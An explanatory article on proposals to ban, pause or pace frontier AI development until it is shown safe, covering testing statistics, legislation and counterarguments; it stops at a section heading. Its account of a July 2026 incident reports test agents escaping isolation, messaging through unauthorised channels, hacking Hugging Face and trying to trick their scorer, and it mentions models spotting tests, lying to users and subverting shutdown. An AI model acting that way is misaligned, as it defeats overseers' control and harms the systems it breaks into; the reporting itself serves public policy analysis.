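# Can AI development be halted until AI is proven reliable? The debate over bans, pauses and partial measures

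## What it means to demand absolute reliability from AI

Since at least 2023, scientists, politicians, campaigners and employees of AI companies have argued over whether advanced AI development should stop or slow down until someone can show that the systems are safe. They mostly argue about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and whatever comes after them. Some want a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains. Others would accept a temporary halt, a slower pace or rules for particular uses. Still others think any halt would fail or do harm.

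Demanding absolute reliability means demanding that a system never fail in some specified harmful way. A system that fails that way once in a million uses does not meet the demand, however useful it is. Whether anyone could meet it depends first on what people can know about an AI model, which depends on how developers make it.

### Trained, not written

An engineer who wants to know why an ordinary computer program did something can read its instructions. Developers train frontier models instead of writing out instructions for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, describes how this training works. Developers feed very large amounts of data through a network of simple processing units. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units (the "weights"), and the process repeats. The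 network learns the patterns it uses from the data, so there is no written record of them that an engineer could simply look up.

Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, similarly says in *An Alien Mind* that AI is "grown more than designed". Studying it resembles neuroscience, Pachocki writes, because researchers can find small mechanisms inside a model but cannot describe its overall behaviour in terms they fully understand. OpenAI's large training runs are experiments, and the results sometimes surprise the people who run them. Pachocki also concedes that the field has no satisfactory theory of generalization, meaning how a model will apply what it learned in training to situations that training did not include.

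Without such a theory, developers learn how a model behaves by running it and observing what it does, which gives them real but incomplete knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testers can miss dangerous abilities.

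### Four standards of proof

People who want AI "proven safe" can mean at least four different things by it.

The strictest standard is mathematical proof. In formal verification, engineers state exactly what a system must never do and then prove that it cannot do it. A computer can check each step of the proof. For example, engineers could prove that the software of a railway crossing never raises the barrier while a train is on the line. Only a proof provides absolute reliability, and only for the property that the engineers managed to specify.

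A numerical limit on the chance of failure is less strict than a demand for absolute reliability because it allows some failures. For example, a regulator might license a model only if it gives a usable answer to fewer than one in a million requests for help with a biological weapon.

The next standard is broad scientific consensus. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a statement on superintelligence. Its signatories want superintelligence prohibited until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and controllably and strong public support. This standard's place in the ranking is approximate, because scientists might refuse to agree without a proof or might settle for a long record of good tests.

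The mildest standard is reasonable care, judged by testing. A developer meets it by running the tests that a competent and prudent developer would run, fixing the problems they reveal, and perhaps letting outsiders check the work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks for roughly this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that companies should take adequate time to align their models (make them pursue what people actually intend) and to safeguard them, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they have done so.

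Some of the disagreement comes from people arguing against a standard that their opponents did not propose. The objection that nobody can prove a neural network safe is a good reply to someone who wants a mathematical proof, but a much weaker one to someone who wants expert consensus or a competent audit.

### How much a clean test shows

A numerical ceiling may look like a comfortable retreat from proof. It is less comfortable once one works out how many tests it takes.

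Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that one use has no bearing on the next. The chance that it gets through a single trial is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets through n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now testers run n trials and see no failure at all. How large could p still be? The usual convention is to look for the value of p at which so clean a run would have happened only 5% of the time:

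(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

By the "rule of three", if a system shows no failures in n trials, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Medicine has used the rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it for samples of more than 30 patients and advised surgeons to keep it in mind when they have not yet seen a disastrous complication. Drug companies still apply it when a trial finds no cases of a particular side effect, according to the review *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

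The same rule gives the number of trials needed to support a claimed failure rate. For a rate below one in a million, 3/n must equal 1/1,000,000, so testers need about three million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need about 4.7 million trials in all, with no second failure. Systems that meet the standard will often fail this test. A model that fails once in two million uses is twice as reliable as the standard requires, yet it has only about a 22% chance of completing three million trials without a failure. Nor is the standard especially strict, since it would still permit a thousand failures a day in a system used a billion times a day.

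Current safety tests are much smaller than this. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight widely used sets of test prompts, the largest of which has 2,100. A model that passes every prompt in that set could still have a failure rate as high as about one in 700. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times would pass the whole set 81% of the time. Kaur does not conclude that testing is worthless. For a harm that occurs once in a hundred answers, 299 prompts without a failure are enough to keep the chance of wrongly passing a model below 5%. The difficulty is with rare harms, which may well include the catastrophic ones, though nobody has good measurements of how rare those are.

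All of this assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, that testers notice every failure, and that the system in use is the one they tested. Independence is the easiest to lose, because people who write test prompts tend to produce groups of paraphrases. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per group and only a mild correlation between the answers, a test provides about 29% of the information its size suggests. A test that required three million independent trials would then require roughly ten million. Strictly speaking, testing would also have to start over with each new model.

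The rule does not hold against an adversary because it assumes that inputs are drawn at random. An attacker searches for the one phrasing in a million that works and then uses it every time, so the system's failure rate on the attacker's inputs is close to 100% while the measured average stays at one in a million.

Test results can also mislead without any malicious use, if a model is used in a different setting from the one it was tested in. If a model behaves harmfully on inputs that are rare in the tests, a clean result puts no upper limit on how often the harm will appear where those inputs are common. Kaur compared two popular test sets with 9,089 real queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the tests match real attacks. If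 a model can recognise a test, the problem becomes systematic, because the test itself is then a distinct setting in which the model may behave differently.

Skilled attackers can reduce the number of tests needed. A team's attacks might draw out the harm nine times in ten when a model is unsafe and once in ten when it is acceptable. On Kaur's figures, one failed campaign by that team would be as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 fixed prompts aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm. But the team has to know its success rates, which means trying the attack on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the rates.

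### Prohibition, pause, pacing and staged deployment

A proposal to halt AI development needs both a standard of reliability and a description of what must wait until AI meets it. People also use the same words for different things when they describe what must wait.

| | What it stops | For whom | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Development of a whole class of AI | Everyone a law or treaty can reach | Indefinitely, or until a stated condition holds |
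| Pause | Training or release of models above some level | Developers who agree, or whom governments compel | A set date, or the end of some preparation |
| Pacing | Nothing outright; it limits how fast capabilities grow | One company at first, then companies and countries together | As long as safeguards lag behind capabilities |
| Staged deployment | Wider or less supervised use of one finished model | That model's developer | Results at the current stage are good enough |

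The 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a prohibition that could be lifted if certain conditions were met, and that would not affect today's chatbots. The institute behind it also issued the best-known call for a pause, a March 2023 letter asking for a six-month halt to AI training. Silicon Valley did not heed the letter, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025).

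People who agree that AI is dangerous have struggled to agree on what a pause is. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* recounts a 2023 debate in which nobody would defend a simple six-month pause. One camp wanted to save the pause until just before models became dangerous, when researchers would have the most advanced systems to study. Another wanted it to last until governments had set up a regulator, and a third wanted a total stop. They largely agreed that a halt would apply to models above some threshold, such as those trained with more computing power than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Work on smaller models could continue, perhaps under a regulator.

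Pacing is the newest of the four terms in general use. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", that asks for the means to slow development if necessary but not for a stop. Amodei, who signed the letter, also says that pacing does not mean halting training. His plan binds more parties at each stage. Anthropic first commits to admitting outside evaluators, then companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and finally democratic governments try to bring in authoritarian ones.

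The release of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol is a recent example of staged deployment. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI received a request to restrict the release until it could offer assurances about the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The model already existed by then, and conditions on release do not restrict training or how a company uses a model internally.

### Once development is underway

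Insisting on proof is easiest before a technology exists, and AI is well past that point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Companies are also investing hundreds of billions in the infrastructure. Although past spending is not in itself a reason to continue, the chips and data centres already bought make the next model cheaper to build than it would otherwise be, and the people who financed them stand to lose money if they sit idle.

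AI systems had almost a billion users by early 2026. A halt to new training would leave those users with the systems they have, but a strict standard that also applied to existing systems would take away tools that people and firms have already arranged their work around.

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anybody can download, run and modify them. Once released, such a model cannot be recalled, its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can run it where nobody monitors the results. A ban could cover future models, but it could not retrieve the copies people have already downloaded.

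### The July 2026 incident

All sides of this debate refer to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests on several models working as agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got around the controls meant to isolate them, exchanged messages through unauthorised channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any human directing the attack.

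METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, investigated the agents' behaviour with OpenAI's cooperation and without payment. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. In the agents' recorded reasoning, the most common rationale for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI says that its scorer lacked the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the effort did not improve their scores. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company did not learn its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later.

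The incident can't tell us how often ordinary products fail, because the models were running with reduced safeguards, some had far more room to reason than OpenAI's customers get, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. But it shows that such models can do this, and no number of clean tests elsewhere would change that. The week's delay also matters for measuring reliability, because a failure that nobody notices is counted as a success. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype for internal use only, so rules that begin at release would not have covered it.

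OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", as do the sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California. The sponsors want companies to agree on a pacing framework that third parties can verify, but they do not regard it as a substitute for legislation (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over much of the internet. The Future of Life Institute lists the incident as a loss of control. US congressman Josh Gottheimer considers it a reason for mandatory rules (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*).

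David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, drew the opposite lesson from the breach. Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese open model to defend itself because the guardrails on American models got in the way. Sacks, quoted in Fortune, said this showed that limits on American models only make the country less competitive. The legal scholar Kate Klonick distrusts the whole story of an AI gone rogue. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) warns that self-serving hype about the breach is steering regulators toward the wrong fixes.

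## The case for prohibiting advanced AI until it is shown to be safe

Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator from Vermont, saw the incidents of summer 2026 as a reason to stop AI development. In an August letter, covered in Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026), he told AI companies that they were spending heavily on a technology that "nobody can fully understand, predict or control". He cited models that had gone rogue at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and researchers who had used AI to develop new viruses. Less than a month later he proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. He was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

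Supporters of a prohibition disagree about what it should cover and what conditions should end it, but they mostly share one line of reasoning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long worked on the dangers of superintelligence, published one of the fullest versions of this argument, along with a draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025).

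### The argument

It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If people lose control of a superintelligent system, they will not get it back.
2. Nobody yet knows how to build such a system so that it stays under control.
3. Trial and error, the usual way of making a technology safe, fails when the first serious error is final.
4. Developers should therefore have to show that a system is safe before they build it. Others should not have to show that it is dangerous.

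The fear of permanently losing control of AI comes from how quickly it might improve. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* describes a company whose internal model becomes better than its top researchers at improving AI. The company would have a strong incentive to automate its research, and AI systems would begin to produce their own more capable successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. The institute calls the start of an intelligence explosion "a point of no return".

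Scher and colleagues distinguish this danger from AI's other risks. They think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted cyberattacks, mass unemployment or even war. But a superintelligence might disempower people deliberately, to keep them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with human survival. The July incident doesn't test this claim, because people could still investigate it afterwards.

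The evidence that nobody can make such systems safe comes from today's models. Developers cannot directly set a network's goals, and they haven't solved problems that should be far easier than controlling a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still find "jailbreaks", inputs that draw out answers the developer tried to prevent, and that models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. The inference from these failures is reasonable but not conclusive, because a model that can be jailbroken has a different fault from a model that pursues its own goals, and developers might make progress on one fault without the other.

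Engineers and doctors have learned a great deal from accidents in aviation and medicine. Scher and colleagues expect this kind of trial and error to fail with superintelligence, because the hardest problems would appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are wrong, and a superintelligence's faults would show up first in milder form in weaker models, developers can study them there, and the July incident was a useful lesson. If they are right, fixing the weaker models gives little assurance about the stronger ones. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

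This argument leads naturally to putting the burden of proof on developers. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus and sponsors the ban with Sanders, objects to companies making voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk. That "is not how this works in any other industry", he says in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Sanders argues that if the companies' leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced.

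Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of disaster would be enough to justify a prohibition. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. These figures are opinions, and most respondents gave lower ones. Some advocates of prohibition are close to certain of disaster. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the same institute, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction.

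A 10% chance that advanced AI kills about eight billion people amounts to an expected 800 million deaths, and a 1% chance to 80 million. Nuclear regulators require strict precautions against far smaller expected losses. An opponent who accepts the rest of the argument must therefore argue that the probability is very low, or show that a ban would not reduce it or that waiting would do more harm than it prevents.

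Scher and colleagues concede that bans are not usually the best way to handle dangerous technologies. They also acknowledge that their plan has drawbacks. It would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, expose sensitive information to inspectors, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some opportunities for authoritarian power. They accept these drawbacks because they consider racing toward superintelligence worse.

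### From a six-month pause to an open-ended ban

The encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban* traces the idea of a ban to debates early this century, when thinkers such as Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that self-improving AI could advance faster than humans could oversee it. The Future of Life Institute's open letter brought the idea to a wide public in March 2023.

The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, it asked governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and Elon Musk.

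No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. That May, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but did not call for a halt to AI development. In July, Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, cited the 2023 letter in a March 2026 bill to halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. According to the forum post *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, the halt would last until Congress passed a law to keep AI companies from releasing products that threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". The sponsors had worries besides extinction, and the bill's text, published by the U.S. Congress,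 also quotes Bill Gates's prediction that humans "won't be needed for most things".

By then the campaigners had changed their demand. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed, calls for a prohibition that would continue until its two conditions were met. A six-month pause ends unless somebody extends it, so the new demand moves the burden to the people who want to build superintelligence.

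The requirement for scientific consensus concerns safety, while the one for public buy-in concerns whether people want superintelligence at all, so the ban could remain even if every scientist agreed the technology was safe. The statement doesn't specify how large a majority makes a consensus, which scientists count, or who would measure public support. Experts are so divided now that neither side could expect the ban to end soon.

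In November 2025 Scher and colleagues described how such a prohibition might work. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use, and inspectors would track the chips. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, because these would let developers train more capable models with the same amount of computation.

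The limit is low because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit. People could keep using current applications, but nobody could train another model of that size. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence without the catastrophic risks, which might take decades.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

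Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, ten times the limit in the draft treaty. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules.

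After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to file its plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Because these requirements would begin before release, they would also cover models that a company keeps for internal use. The new agency would also monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command. If a company built a superintelligence, the agency would oversee its destruction.

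Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar compare this term to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

An American law would not bind other countries, so the bill would also make it US policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. The new department would work on this with the State Department. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without an agreement abroad. Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", managed to negotiate a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev (Cappelletti, 2026,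 *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The treaty shows that rivals can sometimes agree. But it doesn't support halting American work immediately and leaving the agreement for later, as the bill would, because Reagan and Gorbachev gave up their missiles together.

### Whether the ban would cover today's models

The Act's scope depends on which systems count as superintelligent, and its sponsors have described them in several ways. Their 3 September summary includes any system that can "match or exceed" people's cognitive abilities over "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

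Read literally, that definition may describe systems already in use. It doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average adult or an expert, or how many tasks make a broad range. Most people use "superintelligence" to mean something beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that equals human reasoning, but the word "match" removes that difference. On the day the sponsors announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as AGI. If he was right, the proposed law would have banned anyone from deploying Astra or developing it further from the day it came out, and the new agency would have had to supervise its destruction.

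The sponsors presumably didn't want that. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, and speaks hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The version they introduced on 23 September is also narrower. According to Stan, to be covered, a system now has to exceed human performance in most domains or tasks, rather than just match it, or be able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Which systems the bill covers still depends heavily on whether they are compared with an average adult or an expert.

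Other definitions avoid the comparison with people. A 2025 bill from Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, includes long periods of autonomous operation in its description of superintelligence, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. In a clip on Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar describes AI so powerful that it is beyond human ability "to control it or turn it off". His definition fits the argument for a ban better than any test score, since the advocates fear losing control of AI. But it would make a poor legal test, because regulators might not learn that a system met it until they tried to switch it off and failed.

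The Act tries to stop developers earlier by also banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". This provision is the most likely to cover existing models. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the bill lists six such traits and that any one is enough for a ban. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors say in their press release that today's models can do both.

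A press release does not bind a court, so a judge might decide that automating research means automating all of it, which current models cannot do without people. The phrase "greatly accelerate" is harder to interpret so narrowly. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. The list also includes the capacity to deceive humans, and researchers have already documented models lying to users.

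If a model had one of these traits, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy it, even inside a company. Its developer would have to remove the trait or give up the model. But the ability to speed up AI research is largely skill at writing code and running experiments, so removing it would take away much of what customers pay for. The developer would then have to convince the department that the ability was gone, and tests that found no sign of it would not be enough on their own.

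The word "possess" might also cover people who have downloaded an open-weight model, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. As introduced, then, the Act could come close to banning the frontier models now in use.

Better drafting could fix part of this, for instance by stating how much acceleration is too much, but anyone who accepts the argument for a ban would still face a dilemma over when it should apply. By their own reasoning, a law that applies only once a system is superintelligent would come too late. A law that applies early enough will restrict systems that people find useful and that may never become dangerous. Scher and colleagues wanted to halt development before AI could automate AI research. A year later, that automation has partly begun, and politicians are drafting rules for it.

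### Prospects in Congress

The bill had little chance of passing, according to Cappelletti. Members of the Republican-controlled Congress of 2026 had struggled to agree on much weaker rules, and President Donald Trump had resisted calls for greater oversight. But several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but did not endorse the ban, preferring "a more measured approach".

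Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January 2027. Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives regard the ban as a top priority for Congress and for potential Democratic presidential candidates. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

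Casar now talks about a "skinny bill" that would forbid only recursive self-improvement until people have better control of the situation, and he hopes some Republicans might support it. The bill would drop the new department and most of the disputed definitions. It would also depend entirely on the term "recursive self-improvement," which the current Act uses only once and does not define.

### What would count as safe enough

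None of the main proposals makes mathematical proof its condition for lifting a halt.

| Proposal | What would stop | What would lift the halt | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months, used to write audited safety protocols | Laboratories and outside experts, or governments |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | Scientists and the public, with no named body |
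| Draft international agreement, November 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ operations and some research | The ability to build superintelligence without catastrophic risk | A council led by the United States and China |
| Data-centre bill, March 2026 | Building and upgrading of AI data centres | A federal AI safety law | Congress |
| Sanders–Casar Act, pause | Development of systems at or above 10²⁵ operations | A working department with rules, then approval of individual systems | The new department |
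| Sanders–Casar Act, ban | Superintelligence and its precursors | No condition | Congress, by changing the law |

The Act fits the slogan "prohibit until proven safe" poorly. Its pause would end once officials had written rules, even if researchers had learned nothing more about controlling AI. Those rules would determine how much safety the department required, and could set a numerical limit on failures or require only competent testing. The ban on superintelligence, by contrast, has no end condition, so Congress would have to change the law to lift it, even after a flawless proof of safety.

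The draft treaty comes closest to requiring that alignment be solved first. Scher and colleagues want to delay superintelligence until "critical alignment challenges" are solved. They don't expect regulators to solve them by writing better standards, because regulators don't know how to align advanced AI either. Hawley's bill is milder and would forbid companies to deploy advanced AI unless they complied with a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations.

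Since these proposals don't demand proof, their supporters have to say what evidence they would accept. If no realistic set of experiments could produce a scientific consensus, a conditional ban would be permanent in practice, and its supporters would need to defend it as a permanent ban.

### How few countries would have to act

Even people who accept the argument often dismiss a ban as unrealistic because they believe nearly every country would have to join. PauseAI, a campaign group that organises protests outside AI laboratories, replies that very few would. The group's *The Feasibility of a Pause* argues that a ban in the United States alone, or even just in California, would pause the development of cutting-edge models. PauseAI says China and the rest of the world are "pretty far behind" and could join a treaty somewhat later.

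PauseAI argues that a ban is practical because so few companies produce advanced chips. Nvidia designs the most advanced AI processors, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print their finest features. PauseAI describes each as the only company that can do its part. Governments could therefore control the hardware for the largest models by regulating a handful of firms, though Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States would all have to cooperate. PauseAI also expects the first ban to create pressure for others, because a government that recognised uncontrollable AI as a danger to its own population would see foreign development as a threat to national security and try to stop it.

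PauseAI adds that a pause should be easier than other regulation because it would not take away products that people already enjoy. This is true of a limit on training new and larger models, but it would not be true of the Sanders–Casar Act if the act's list of precursor traits covers models already in use.

Scher and colleagues want a halt as much as PauseAI does, but they are much less hopeful about a country acting alone. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China agreed to pause, without enforcement elsewhere, the next competitor might take a couple of years. These estimates only cover reaching the current frontier, and nobody knows how far beyond it superintelligence lies. If Chinese companies then advanced as fast as American ones would have, an American ban would delay superintelligence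 by roughly six months. The delay would be longer if a shortage of chips slowed the Chinese companies, or if the United States used the time to bring China into an agreement.

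## The case that AI development cannot and should not be stopped

Opponents of a halt often make two claims together. One is that a halt cannot happen, because governments would refuse it or cheat on it, or because the technology has spread too far. The other is that a halt should not happen, because it would do more harm than good. These claims need different evidence, since proving that a halt is impossible does not show that it would be bad. If a worldwide halt is impossible, the harms that matter are those of a failed attempt, such as one country stopping while the others carry on.

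### The Trump administration's position

Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. President Trump responded the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026). He accepted that there could be guardrails but named none, and he blamed unidentified "negative forces" for warnings about things that "won't happen". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that a day later he called the warnings a hoax in a live phone call with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

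The administration has taken the same position abroad. Stan (2026) reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that, according to an official, the US would press the G20 countries not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Gold (2026) argues in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that by late September Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" set him apart even from China's leader, Xi Jinping.

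Trump's tone softened a little in the autumn. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November he called AI "almost completely good" but said that its "bad elements" needed careful management. *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) quotes him as then rejecting "any form of globalist regulation", while *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (Business Standard, 2026) has "robust" instead of "globalist". The difference matters because a president who opposes only globalist rules could still accept strict American ones.

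The administration has been more willing to intervene than its statements suggest. An executive order in June let companies decide whether the government reviewed their new models. That same month, the government blocked two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because officials feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar notes that it had to use export control law because it had no law specific to AI. The American government can therefore stop an American company's model when it wants to, so the claim that a halt is impossible can only apply to developers in other countries.

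David Sacks, who now co-chairs a White House advisory council, says that if AI company leaders don't want to build superintelligence, they can agree among themselves not to build it. He suspects that they want rules that would hobble newer competitors, and that they fear lawsuits if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. Howell (2026), in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, also wants AI leaders to look for solutions themselves before turning to politicians. Amodei replies that restraint by one company would not be enough.

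Sacks may be right about the motives, but a company can have selfish reasons for describing a real danger. His suggestion is also hard to reconcile with his warning in June, reported by Moriarty (2026) in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, that overregulation could make the United States lose its lead of six to nine months. If American companies slowed down by agreement, they would lose as much of that lead as if a law had slowed them.

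### Handing the lead to China

The China argument has support in both American parties. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer warning against falling behind. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the argument more fully, saying that advocates of a unilateral halt overlook how it might erode existing American advantages. It cites the Soviet Union, which ignored a treaty against biological weapons during the Cold War and raced ahead with developing them, and concludes that good actors will need AI to block bad ones.

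The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* uses nuclear weapons as its precedent. Five recognised states had them when the nonproliferation treaty began, and four more countries have acquired them since. The article credits American military guarantees, more than the treaty, with keeping most allies from building their own. It adds that Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites, so a country that gave up advanced AI would be disarming while under attack.

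These arguments weigh much more heavily against one country stopping alone than against countries stopping together, and the best replies start from that difference. AEI also published *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), which argues that the United States could slow down if it seriously pursued matching restraint from China. The Center for American Progress (2026), a left-leaning think tank, urged both governments to use their September talks to discuss moderating the speed of development. It did not expect a treaty, but thought it would be more foolish not to try. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi called at the November summit for AI to remain under human control. That falls far short of an offer to stop, and whether either side would keep such a promise is a separate question.

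A country that leads in AI could also use its lead to pause. Astral Codex Ten describes one camp in the 2023 debate that reasoned that if the West were two years ahead of China, it could pause for slightly less than two years and still stay ahead. On Sacks's figure, the limit would be six to nine months, and a cautious government would pause for less time because nobody can measure the lead exactly.

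"Whoever wins AI wins" is true only if the winner stays in control of what it has built. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, told television interviewers that developers are building a mind without understanding what it wants. If he is right, the country that finishes first will also be the first to lose control of its AI. Falling behind a rival really could be a disaster, though, if he is wrong and AI remains an obedient tool.

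### Whether a halt could hold

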